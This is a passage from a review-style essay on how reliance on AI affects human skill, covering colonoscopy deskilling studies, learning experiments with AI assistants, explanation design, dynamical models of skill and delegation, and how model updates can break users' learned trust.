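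*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Doctors working without AI found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger, and they found invasive cancer more than twice as often. Such distraction would be a harm during use, not a loss of skill. The patients may also have differed in ways that the matching did not capture.

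A Norwegian study comes closest to the switch-off test. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each worked first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma. The inexperienced endoscopists had performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study.

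| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while it was running. After the researchers removed it, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding such a polyp were 0.93 times their starting level (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, although the two studies measured different things and a smaller loss remains possible.

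Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. The drop may disappear after AI is removed, which would fit a lapse in attention better than lost skill. But the Norwegian study reports only an average for the whole period after removal, so it can't show whether the endoscopists recovered in days or weeks, or whether their performance had dropped at all. It also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish endoscopists missed. Three of its seven inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

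Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who trained conventionally. However, the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists.

### People who are still learning

Experiments outside medicine give clearer evidence about learners, because researchers could randomly assign who received AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

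Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, reports that engineers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an engineer needs most to catch an AI's mistakes. The engineers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. None of the engineers knew Trio beforehand, so this is evidence of never-skilling.

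The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the AI. They identified six patterns.

| Use of the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
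| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 engineers who used the AI to understand the work scored about 69% on average, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. The 12 who mostly handed the work over averaged about 33%. This difference could mean that explanations protect learning, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the engineers chose how to use the AI. Someone curious enough to ask for an explanation might have done well anyway.

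*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants. Two tested fractions and one tested reading comprehension, which participants had mostly learned at school. One group could get correct answers from GPT-5 in a sidebar during the practice problems. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everybody the same three problems. The table covers the participants who remained after exclusions.

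| Final problems | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably inflated. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers selected people with a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

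Fifteen minutes is too short for adults to forget how to subtract fractions. The participants who had used AI had practised less, and some may also have become less willing to make an effort. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by skipping problems. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they do not know whether the drop in performance passes quickly or lasts for hours or days.

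In contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* found that students given access to AI while learning did better than other students on a later test without AI. In this experiment with 211 students, Contractor and Reyes (2026) measured a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, part of which remained a week later. There was still a gain when they excluded students who had broken the rule against using AI in the test. The gain was concentrated among students who had asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had access to AI.

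### After years of automation

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens over a career, so the evidence on that comes from older kinds of automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

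This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected fine control to fade without use, but it supports her concern about knowledge and about operators' mental picture of what the system is doing. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the thinking tasks, so staying engaged may preserve those skills. But the researchers had no measurements from before the pilots began using automation, so they could not calculate how much skill each pilot had lost. All the pilots had also learned to fly by hand, unlike a doctor who trains with AI from the start.

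In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a firm that had used software for years to keep the accounts of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using it, the accountants discovered that they could no longer do work that had once been routine. The case shows that a loss of skill can stay hidden for as long as the software works. A case study of one firm can't show how common such losses are, and it doesn't measure them as a test would.

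The accountants' software did the work for them, whereas an endoscopist using AI still moves the camera, looks at the bowel wall and decides what to remove. This continued practice may be why the colonoscopy studies have found no lasting loss of skill. Dermatologists would be closer to the accountants' position if their clinic let software clear harmless-looking moles without a doctor.

### Whether explanations protect skill

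The systems in the colonoscopy studies mark a suspicious spot without giving a reason, so these studies do not test whether explanations reduce deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues mention explainable AI as a possible remedy but did not try it. The direct evidence comes from short experiments in which people learned with explanations and then worked without them.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments in which participants made decisions about nutrition with simulated AI advice. In the first, participants saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing. They made better decisions than people without help, but they did not learn anything they could use later. In the second, participants made their own choice before seeing the recommendation and explanation, and the result was the same. In the third, participants saw only an explanation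 and had to work out the answer themselves. They made better decisions and also learned.

Melanoma software could differ in the same way. It could display "melanoma, because of this irregular border", or it could mark the border, explain why such borders matter and leave the diagnosis to the dermatologist. She can accept the first display's answer without thinking about the reason, but the second display requires her to use the reason to reach an answer.

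Later work suggests that a system can state its recommendation and still teach if its explanation addresses what the person is likely to think. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of why the AI's choice was better than the one a person would probably make. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' unaided decisions more than ordinary explanations did, without making their aided decisions worse. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised study by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which practising maths with GPT-4 harmed high-school students' later unaided performance. A version designed to tutor students with hints partly prevented the harm.

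These results conflict with part of what premise 1 requires. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than doing the task. The explanations that taught people something required them to do more of the task themselves. Bainbridge similarly doubted that people learn much from displays that are too easy to take in. A dermatologist with two minutes per patient needs an explanation she can check quickly, but that kind of explanation may do little for her skill.

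Explanations can also leave people worse off than having no help. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, looked for Michie's ultra-strong learning, in which the machine teaches people to perform better themselves. A program learned rules for simple two-person games, and people studied them before playing. When the rules were simple enough to take in and reduced the mental work of finding a move, people did significantly better than those who learned on their own. When the rules did not meet these conditions, people did significantly worse, even if the rules were correct.

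Wrong explanations can cause mis-skilling even when the advice they support is right. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) gave 160 participants AI support and found that incorrect explanations of correct advice led people to adopt faulty reasoning and perform worse when they later worked alone. A clinic that checked only the software's diagnoses would miss this problem, because the diagnoses would be correct even as the dermatologist learned to look for features unrelated to melanoma.

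Explanations in their usual form, a recommendation with reasons attached, therefore give little support to Premise 3. People learn from reasons when they have to use them, and most advisory software doesn't require them to.

### How fast skills fade, and what nobody has measured

The available studies do not establish how fast skill fades. Willingness to work without help can fall within minutes, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Attention may decline within three months, if AI caused the Polish result. The accountants' loss of routine knowledge was discovered after years, but nobody had tested them in the meantime, so they may have lost it much earlier. The best evidence of lasting loss concerns knowledge of procedures and of what a system is doing. Practised hand control seems to last longer. Experienced endoscopists may keep their ability to spot growths as long as they continue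 searching for them, although the Norwegian study followed only six.

The colonoscopy studies measure doctors' unaided skill, but not how often they catch the machine's errors as they get used to it. A doctor might still be good at finding growths on her own but no longer question the software when she uses it. To detect this, researchers would have to insert known machine errors into doctors' work and repeat the test over several years. They could compare doctors who see only the machine's answer, doctors who also see its reasons, and doctors who see the reasons but have to supply the answer themselves. No study described here has done this with professionals, and the experiments in which people learned from explanations covered only short tasks.

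Mis-skilling in routine practice is also unexplored. It would be hard to detect in a clinic where staff and software make the same mistakes, because nobody there would have a reason to doubt the answer. Some skills may be safe to lose, but a hospital can decide which ones only if it knows what skills its staff are losing.

Ordinary records are unlikely to provide this knowledge. Suppose the detection rate falls from 28.4% to 25.4%, half the drop estimated in the Polish study. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 3,400 examinations from before the change and as many from after it. The Polish study had 795 and 648. An endoscopist who performs 300 colonoscopies a year would need more than 11 years to reach 3,400, so her detection rate could fall this much without anyone being able to distinguish the fall from chance.

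## Dependence and how skill and reliance drive each other

In most studies of lost skill, the researchers or the employer decide how much people use the AI. In everyday work, people partly decide this themselves, and they are more likely to hand a case to the AI if they doubt they could handle it alone. Losing skill can therefore lead people to rely on the AI more, which gives them less practice and erodes their skill further. Premise 4 is that reliance nevertheless settles at a level where people can still withdraw it.

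### Heavy reliance without dependence

How often people use a machine does not show whether they depend on it. Suppose the operators in a grid control room follow their software's advice in 95% of cases. Once a month they work a full day without it, and their error rate on those days stays within the allowed limit. They rely heavily on the software but do not depend on it. A clinic's doctors who consult their software in only 5% of cases may depend on it if those cases are rare tumours that none of them can diagnose without it.

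The table applies the definition to these two invented cases, to an invented radiology department, and to two real groups from the studies of skill.

| Case | Without the machine | Dependent? |
|---|---|---|
| Control room that follows advice in 95% of cases | Error rate stays within the limit | No |
| Clinic that uses software for rare tumours only | Nobody can diagnose those tumours | Yes, for those tumours |
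| Norwegian endoscopists after the AI was gone | Detection close to its starting level | Probably not |
| Accountants whose firm dropped its asset software | Could no longer do routine work | Yes |
| Radiologists who read 120 scans a day with AI and 80 without | Accurate, but 40 patients a day wait | Yes, for lack of staff |

The radiologists are dependent because their hospital has taken on more patients than they can handle alone, not because they have lost skill. Better explanations or more practice would therefore not end the dependence. A team can also become dependent because the limit changes. Doctors who misdiagnose 8% of cases unaided are not dependent under an error limit of 10%, but they become dependent if good software leads the hospital to lower the limit to 5%.

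*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) also judges users' competence without the tool. It calls a tool complementary if the user's competence grows and lasts after the tool is taken away, and competitive if the user becomes more dependent on it with use. Two tools for the same task can have opposite effects. Software that explains its diagnoses could be either type, depending on how the dermatologist uses the explanation.

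### Four terms for systems that can tip

In mathematical models of skill and reliance, an equilibrium is a state that no longer changes once the system reaches it. An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, as a ball returns to the bottom of a valley.

The basin of attraction of a stable equilibrium is the set of all starting points that lead to it. A saddle point is like a mountain pass between two valleys. A ball could in theory rest there, but a slight push would send it down one side or the other. The boundary between the two basins of attraction runs through the saddle point.

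Hysteresis means that undoing a change does not undo its effect. For example, a thermostat may turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21. At 19.5 degrees, the heating is on if the room was colder before and off if it was warmer.

### A model of one person

Huang and Vishnoi describe a person by two numbers between 0 and 1. Skill, θ, measures how well she works alone, and 1 means perfect performance. Delegation, p, is the share of cases she hands to the AI, which has a fixed skill θₐ. The average loss on her own cases is (1 − θ)², and on the AI's cases it is (1 − θₐ)². Skill then changes at the rate

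dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning, and equals the share of cases she does herself times the room she has left to improve. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates and with her current skill. The decay strength Δ sets how strong forgetting is compared with learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near both ends.

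Suppose first that her employer fixes p. Skill stops changing when learning equals forgetting, that is, when (1 − p)(1 − θ) = Δpθ. Solving for θ gives

θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

With a decay strength of 2, someone who delegates 10% of cases ends up with a skill of 0.82, and someone who delegates half ends up with 0.33. Each delegation rate p has only one equilibrium, so starting skill doesn't affect final skill, and delegating a little more lowers final skill only a little.

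This changes when she adjusts p to her experience. In the model she delegates more if the AI's loss is smaller than her own, and less if it is larger:

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here κ sets how fast she adjusts. There are now two stable outcomes. In one she has perfect skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything. The saddle point lies where her skill equals the AI's, because only then does she have no reason to change p. Putting θ = θₐ into the formula for fixed delegation gives its position:

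| AI skill (θₐ) | Skill at the saddle | Delegation at the saddle (Δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5/(0.5 + 1.0) = 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2/(0.2 + 1.6) = 11% |

Solving the equations numerically gives the boundary for other levels of skill. With κ = 3, the value Huang and Vishnoi use in their illustrations, a person with a skill of 0.4 who uses an AI with a skill of 0.5 ends up with high skill if she starts by delegating less than about 24% of her cases. Two such colleagues who start at 20% and 30% therefore end up at opposite extremes. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the threshold falls to about 2%. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI can never make the low-skill basin smaller.

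In the model, even an expert can become dependent on the AI. Someone with a skill of 0.9 is better than an AI with a skill of 0.8, so she starts to delegate less as soon as she compares results. But if she initially delegates more than about 16% of her cases, her skill falls below the AI's before she has cut back enough, and from then on she has a reason to delegate more.

Neither of the model's stable outcomes is cooperation, because either the person or the machine ends up doing all the work. The model therefore doesn't support premise 4. Reliance does settle, but at the low-skill outcome the person can't stop relying on the machine without a large loss, and at the high-skill outcome the person no longer relies on it at all.

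### Early gains and later losses

People adjust their reliance on the AI according to their current results, which don't reveal lost skill while the AI is running. Suppose someone with a skill of 0.4 starts by delegating 30% of her cases to an AI with a skill of 0.8. The table shows what the equations predict for her, with Δ = 2 and κ = 3. A unit of time has no fixed length in days or months.

| Time | Share delegated | Her skill | Loss with AI | Loss if she had never used AI | Her loss if the AI fails |
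|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Her results improve the whole time. Until about time 5, they are roughly as good as they would have been without AI, or better. After that, she would have done better by practising alone. But her loss in an outage has already risen from 0.36 to 0.66 by time 4. If she gave up the AI at time 10 and did every case herself, she would need about 3 units of time to regain the skill she started with.

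Huang and Vishnoi prove that for anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI, there comes a time after which she would always have done better without it. The proof assumes that a person who practises alone approaches perfect performance and so eventually overtakes any imperfect AI. This is a strong assumption, because real dermatologists level off well short of perfection. If the AI is better than a person could ever become, depending on it may make her performance worse only on the days when it fails.

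An employer may have little reason to prevent this. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) draws on work by Caosun and Aral, who define an "augmentation trap" as AI use that leaves a worker worse off over her lifetime than if she had not used AI. The trap can arise when whoever decides on AI use plans less far ahead than the worker, or ignores what skill is worth to her. Output rises in the short run with or without a trap, so a manager who looks only at output cannot tell whether there is one.

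### Adding explanations that teach

In the basic model, people learn nothing from the cases they delegate. Explanations might help them learn from these cases. One way to model this is to add the term λp(1 − θ) to the square bracket in the skill equation. This term and the results derived from it are an illustrative calculation that is not in Huang and Vishnoi's paper, and no one has tested them on data.

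The number λ compares learning from an explained case with learning from practice. If λ = 1, reading the AI's explanation teaches her as much as doing the case herself and finding out whether she was right. If λ = 0, it teaches her nothing. When she delegates everything, her skill settles where λ(1 − θ) = Δθ, which gives

θ = λ/(λ + Δ)

With a decay strength of 2, she ends up with a skill of 0.33 if explanations teach her as much as practice does, and 0 if they teach her nothing. But the low-skill outcome still exists as long as this skill is below the AI's, because she then has no reason to take cases back. It disappears only if λ, the amount an explained case teaches her relative to a case she does herself, exceeds Δθₐ/(1 − θₐ). At this decay strength, λ must be greater than 2 for an AI with a skill of 0.5, and greater than 18 for one with a skill of 0.9.

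Huang and Vishnoi use a more cautious version in their appendix, where the term βp(θₐ − θ) pulls the person's skill towards the AI's rather than towards perfection. Under full delegation, her skill settles at βθₐ/(β + Δ), which is below θₐ if she forgets at all. Learning from the AI raises her skill in the low-skill outcome but does not eliminate that outcome.

| Strength of teaching (λ or β) | Skill if explanations can teach perfection | Skill if people learn towards an AI with skill 0.5 | Skill if people learn towards an AI with skill 0.9 |
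|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Which version fits depends on what the explanations contain. A dermatologist who sees only the software's reasons will tend to learn its mistakes too. This case fits the appendix version, where someone better than the AI gets worse by learning from it. The more generous version fits software that teaches from cases a pathologist has confirmed, because the dermatologist can then learn things the software itself often gets wrong.

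Experiments suggest that λ is small for ordinary explanations. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people learned only when they had to work out the answer from the explanation themselves, which meant they were no longer delegating the decision.

Explanations can also make the AI look better than it is. Huang and Vishnoi show that people who overestimate the AI delegate more and are more likely to end up with low skill. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.8, but its fluent explanations make it seem to be 0.9 and teach as effectively as practice does (λ = 1). Solving the extended model numerically with Δ = 2 and κ = 3 shows that a person with a skill of 0.8 can keep her skill only if she starts by delegating at most about 3.8% of her cases. Without explanations she could have started with up to 11%, so in this example the harm from overestimating the AI outweighs the benefit of the teaching.

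These figures depend heavily on how fast people forget. If the decay strength is 0.1 instead of 2, λ only has to exceed 0.9 for an AI with a skill of 0.9, so explanations nearly as instructive as practice would be enough. Without explanations, the delegation threshold also rises from 11% to 71% when the person and the AI both have a skill of 0.8. Whether explanations that teach can prevent dependence therefore depends mostly on forgetting, and nobody has measured Δ for a clinical skill.

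### A model of a whole profession

People also pick up habits from colleagues. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which each person either works alone or uses AI. A person working alone gets a payoff of b·s, where s is their skill. An AI user gets a − c·x, where a is the benefit of AI, x is the share of people using it, and c is how much the payoff falls as that share grows, because AI users produce similar work and originality has value.

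Skill rises towards 1 while people work alone and falls towards a minimum η while they use AI. From time to time, people compare their payoff with a random colleague's and tend to copy the colleague if that payoff is higher. They also occasionally switch behaviour at random, at a rate m.

Average skill settles at 1 − (1 − η)x. In the simplest version of the model, which treats people who work alone as having average skill, the advantage of using AI over working alone is then a − b + Γx, where

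Γ = b(1 − η) − c

If Γ is positive, each new AI user makes AI more attractive to the rest, because the fall in average skill reduces what people earn alone by more than the lack of originality costs AI users. Random switching works against this by moving people back from whichever option is more common. At equilibrium the two effects balance, which gives

a = b − Γx − m(1 − 2x)/[x(1 − x)]

If the right-hand side always rises with x, each level of AI benefit corresponds to one level of use, but if it falls over some range, the same benefit can correspond to several. The slope of the right-hand side is lowest at x = ½, where it equals 8m − Γ, so two stable outcomes are possible exactly when Γ is greater than 8m.

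In their main example, Frigerio and colleagues set b = 1, η = 0, c = 0.25 and m = 0.002, so Γ is 0.75, far above 8m = 0.016. As the benefit of AI slowly rises, nearly everyone keeps working alone until it reaches 0.925, when nearly everyone switches to AI. If the benefit then falls, people keep using AI until it drops to 0.325. Between these two values, the outcome depends on history. At a benefit of 0.6, the equation gives one stable outcome in which about 0.5% of people use AI and average skill is almost perfect, and another in which 99.4% use AI and hardly anyone can work alone.

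Adoption figures would give little warning of the jump, because under the same equation only about 5% of people use AI just before it. Reversing an improvement would not restore the old way of working. A profession that switched to AI when the benefit reached 0.925 would still be using it if the benefit fell back to 0.6, even though it had worked without AI at that level before.

This simple version overstates the effect. People who work alone have had more practice than average, so AI looks less attractive to anyone comparing the payoffs of people who work alone and people who use AI. Frigerio and colleagues also track each person's skill separately. When skills change about as fast as people switch, the range with two outcomes shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96, and it disappears when skills change about 2.8 times as fast as people switch.

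The population then splits into highly skilled people and people who can barely work without AI. In one set of simulations, average skill stayed near 0.6 while the distribution changed from a cluster around that value to two groups at opposite ends. A hospital that measured only average skill would miss this split, but patients would get worse care if the AI failed when only the less skilled group was on duty.

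### Whether the models fit safety-critical work

Both models show how sensible individual choices could lead to dependence. They can't show how likely this is, because neither team fitted its model to data from real workers. Huang and Vishnoi say their model is meant to show qualitative behaviour, not to be a calibrated model of people. Frigerio and colleagues present their results as consequences of the mechanisms they included, not as forecasts.

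Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, calibrate their model of capability and delegation for education, medicine, navigation and aviation. In the model, human capability collapses abruptly once AI capability passes about 0.85, and the threshold is lower for AI that covers more tasks. Huang and Vishnoi's model has no such universal threshold, because the low-skill basin grows gradually as the AI improves. Park and colleagues validated their model on school test results from 15 countries (102 data points, R² = 0.946). This fit is weak evidence about how relying on AI affects a radiologist's skill, because many other things affect national test scores.

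Describing skill by one number is another simplification. The airline pilots studied by Casner and colleagues kept most of their skill at controlling the plane by hand but had more trouble keeping track of the flight, so one number would have hidden the more serious loss. Huang and Vishnoi also simulated a version with two skills that fade at different rates, and it still had two stable outcomes. But both versions measure a person's average performance, so a dermatologist whose skill has faded only for rare melanomas would look almost unchanged.

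Both models also assume that people respond to performance they can observe, but people may not know how much the AI helps them. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a large behavioural study in which AI could make tasks feel shorter by reducing the effort they took. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that workers may not notice that they are handing thinking over. People who overestimate the AI's help could keep delegating after they stop benefiting, which would make dependence more likely than the basic model predicts.

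In medicine, the dermatologist also has little information for comparing her results with the software's, because outcome feedback is missing. She doesn't always choose how much to delegate, since her clinic may require her to use the software or forbid it for certain patients. In those cases, p is closer to the fixed value that produces only one equilibrium.

The penalty for lost originality, c, suits writing and design better than safety-critical work. A correct diagnosis is worth no less to a patient because other doctors reached the same one. Setting c to zero in the simple version of the population model removes the main limit on AI use and widens the range with two outcomes from 0.325–0.925 to about 0.09–0.91. When every clinic uses the same software, they all make the same mistakes. This is dangerous, but no individual doctor earns less because of it, so it would not slow the spread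 of AI as the originality penalty does.

Huang and Vishnoi's model also assumes that a delegated case provides no practice, but endoscopists keep practising while the AI is running. Their high use of AI might therefore count as a low p in the model, and cooperation in which people keep doing much of the work may be safer than the equations imply.

Handing work to a tool does not always erode skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills, but it leaves open whether generative AI will follow the same pattern. Classrooms are a favourable case because their purpose is to teach, whereas a clinic's main purpose is to treat patients. Still, the calculator studies count against any model in which forgetting always outweighs what people learn with the tool.

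### What would refute them

Huang and Vishnoi predict that people above the estimated boundary will delegate more and lose skill, while those below it will delegate less and improve. For people near the boundary, they expect small changes in early reliance to make a lasting difference. They also expect a more capable AI to lower the boundary, so someone who was safe with the old version may not be safe with the new one.

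The mechanism would be in doubt if the side of the boundary a person starts on did not predict her later unaided performance, if early reliance made no difference among people with equal initial skill, or if better AI did not move the boundary as predicted. To check this, researchers would have to give people randomly chosen cases without AI, because a doctor who chooses which cases to do herself may keep the easy ones. Huang and Vishnoi show how to estimate Δ and κ from such records, but their example uses four periods of made-up data.

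Frigerio and colleagues predict that the gap in average skill between people who work alone and people who use AI depends on two measurable times: how long people keep to the same way of working (τ) and how long an unpractised skill takes to lose half its value (t½). If ρ = 0.69·τ/t½, the gap should be ρ/(1 + ρ) of the skill that people would lose through sustained AI use. When both times are two months, ρ is 0.69 and the gap should be about 41% of that loss. If people keep to the same way of working for much longer, their unaided skill should split into a high group and a low group.

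They also derive a test that needs only one survey of AI use and unaided skill. If the population has reached a steady state and skills change as the model assumes, the gap should equal the variance of skill divided by (1 − η)x(1 − x). A large mismatch would count against the model's account of skill.

Testing premise 4 directly would require following the same professionals for years and recording both how much they rely on the AI and how well they work without it. Most experiments cover only short-term effects, as Frigerio and colleagues point out. The three-year Japanese colonoscopy study measured detection but not how readily doctors accepted the AI's marks. Until researchers collect such records, the only way for an organisation to find out whether it depends on its AI is to withdraw the AI temporarily under controlled conditions and measure what happens.

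## How the machine and its explanations change

The AI in Huang and Vishnoi's model has a fixed skill, so only the person changes. In practice, vendors retrain and replace their systems, sometimes with data that users produced. Premise 5 is that the machine's explanations stay faithful, and the person's understanding of the machine stays valid, after these updates.

A dermatologist whose software never changes can learn where it fails. If she finds that it misses pale melanomas, that stays true for as long as she uses it. In co-evolution, she and the software each adapt to changes in the other. The vendor retrains the software on her diagnoses, she gets used to the new version, and the diagnoses she makes with it become training data for the next one. Many updates fall between these two cases, because the vendor changes the software for reasons unrelated to her and only she has to adapt.

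### A better machine and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses AI to predict which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust its advice on elderly patients. Then the developer replaces it with a version that is right in 98% of cases instead of 95%, but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

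In a hypothetical example with 1,000 patients, the old version of the machine makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. The clinician checks those patients' predictions carefully and catches 80% of the errors, so 10 get through. The new version makes only 20 errors, but they are all on elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks, so all 20 get through. The team's errors double even though the machine's errors fall by more than half.

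The researchers tested this with a game in which online workers sorted objects on an assembly line. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could only learn when their AI partner was wrong, for example on blue squares. If they accepted its answer, they gained 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead get a perfect answer that earned them nothing. Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some workers. If the update only removed old errors, so that the AI now failed only on small blue squares, these workers did better than those whose AI was not updated. If it introduced new errors, they did worse than that group.

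Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. The researchers trained models on 200 examples and then new versions on 5,000 to see how ordinary retraining scores. The table also gives each version's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above one without the outcome (guessing would give 0.5).

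| Prediction | Model | AUC, old | AUC, new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

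Every update improved the model overall, but after one of them it got 60% of the cases it had previously got right wrong. Going from 200 training examples to 5,000 is a bigger change than most vendors would make in one update, so the share of cases that stayed correct may be unusually low here.

An update with a high score can also be unsafe. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the old version was right about 950, and the new one is still right about 930 of those. It therefore scores 98%, even though all of its errors are new. A hospital would also need to know which patients the new errors affect and whether anyone still checks the predictions for those patients.

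Developers can train for compatibility by minimising L + λD instead of L, the usual penalty for errors. The extra term D repeats the penalty for cases that the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of D. Bansal and colleagues found that this could make an update more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could require a larger loss.

Later work found the same problem in language models. In *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), updates turned more correct answers into incorrect ones when the overall gain in accuracy was small. Users may therefore need to give a minor update as much attention as a major one.

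Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. After one update, a model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the new versions failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 that their predecessors had solved.

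They also looked for a signal that would identify the newly wrong answers. On one set of multiple-choice questions, low confidence in the new model identified them fairly well (AUC 0.82 to 0.85), but only among questions the old version was known to have answered correctly. Without that knowledge, which a clinic would rarely have, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. No signal worked best for every task and update.

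### Whether people notice an update

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people use face recognition to identify faces in photographs from the American Civil War. For each of eight searches, the software randomly used an old or a new model without telling them which. When asked whether the model had changed since the last search, people were right 49% of the time, about the same as chance. They also saw changes that had not happened, answering correctly only 38% of the time when the model had stayed the same.

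The new model did much better in a benchmark, finding 76% of the correct matches compared with 54% for the old one. People recognised 63% of the matches in its search results and 56% of those in the old model's results, and they made about as many false identifications with either. Mohanty and colleagues call this a minimal improvement, but their measure leaves out matches that a model never displayed, so it probably understates the benefit. The participants were new to both models, so they had no old habits to unlearn.

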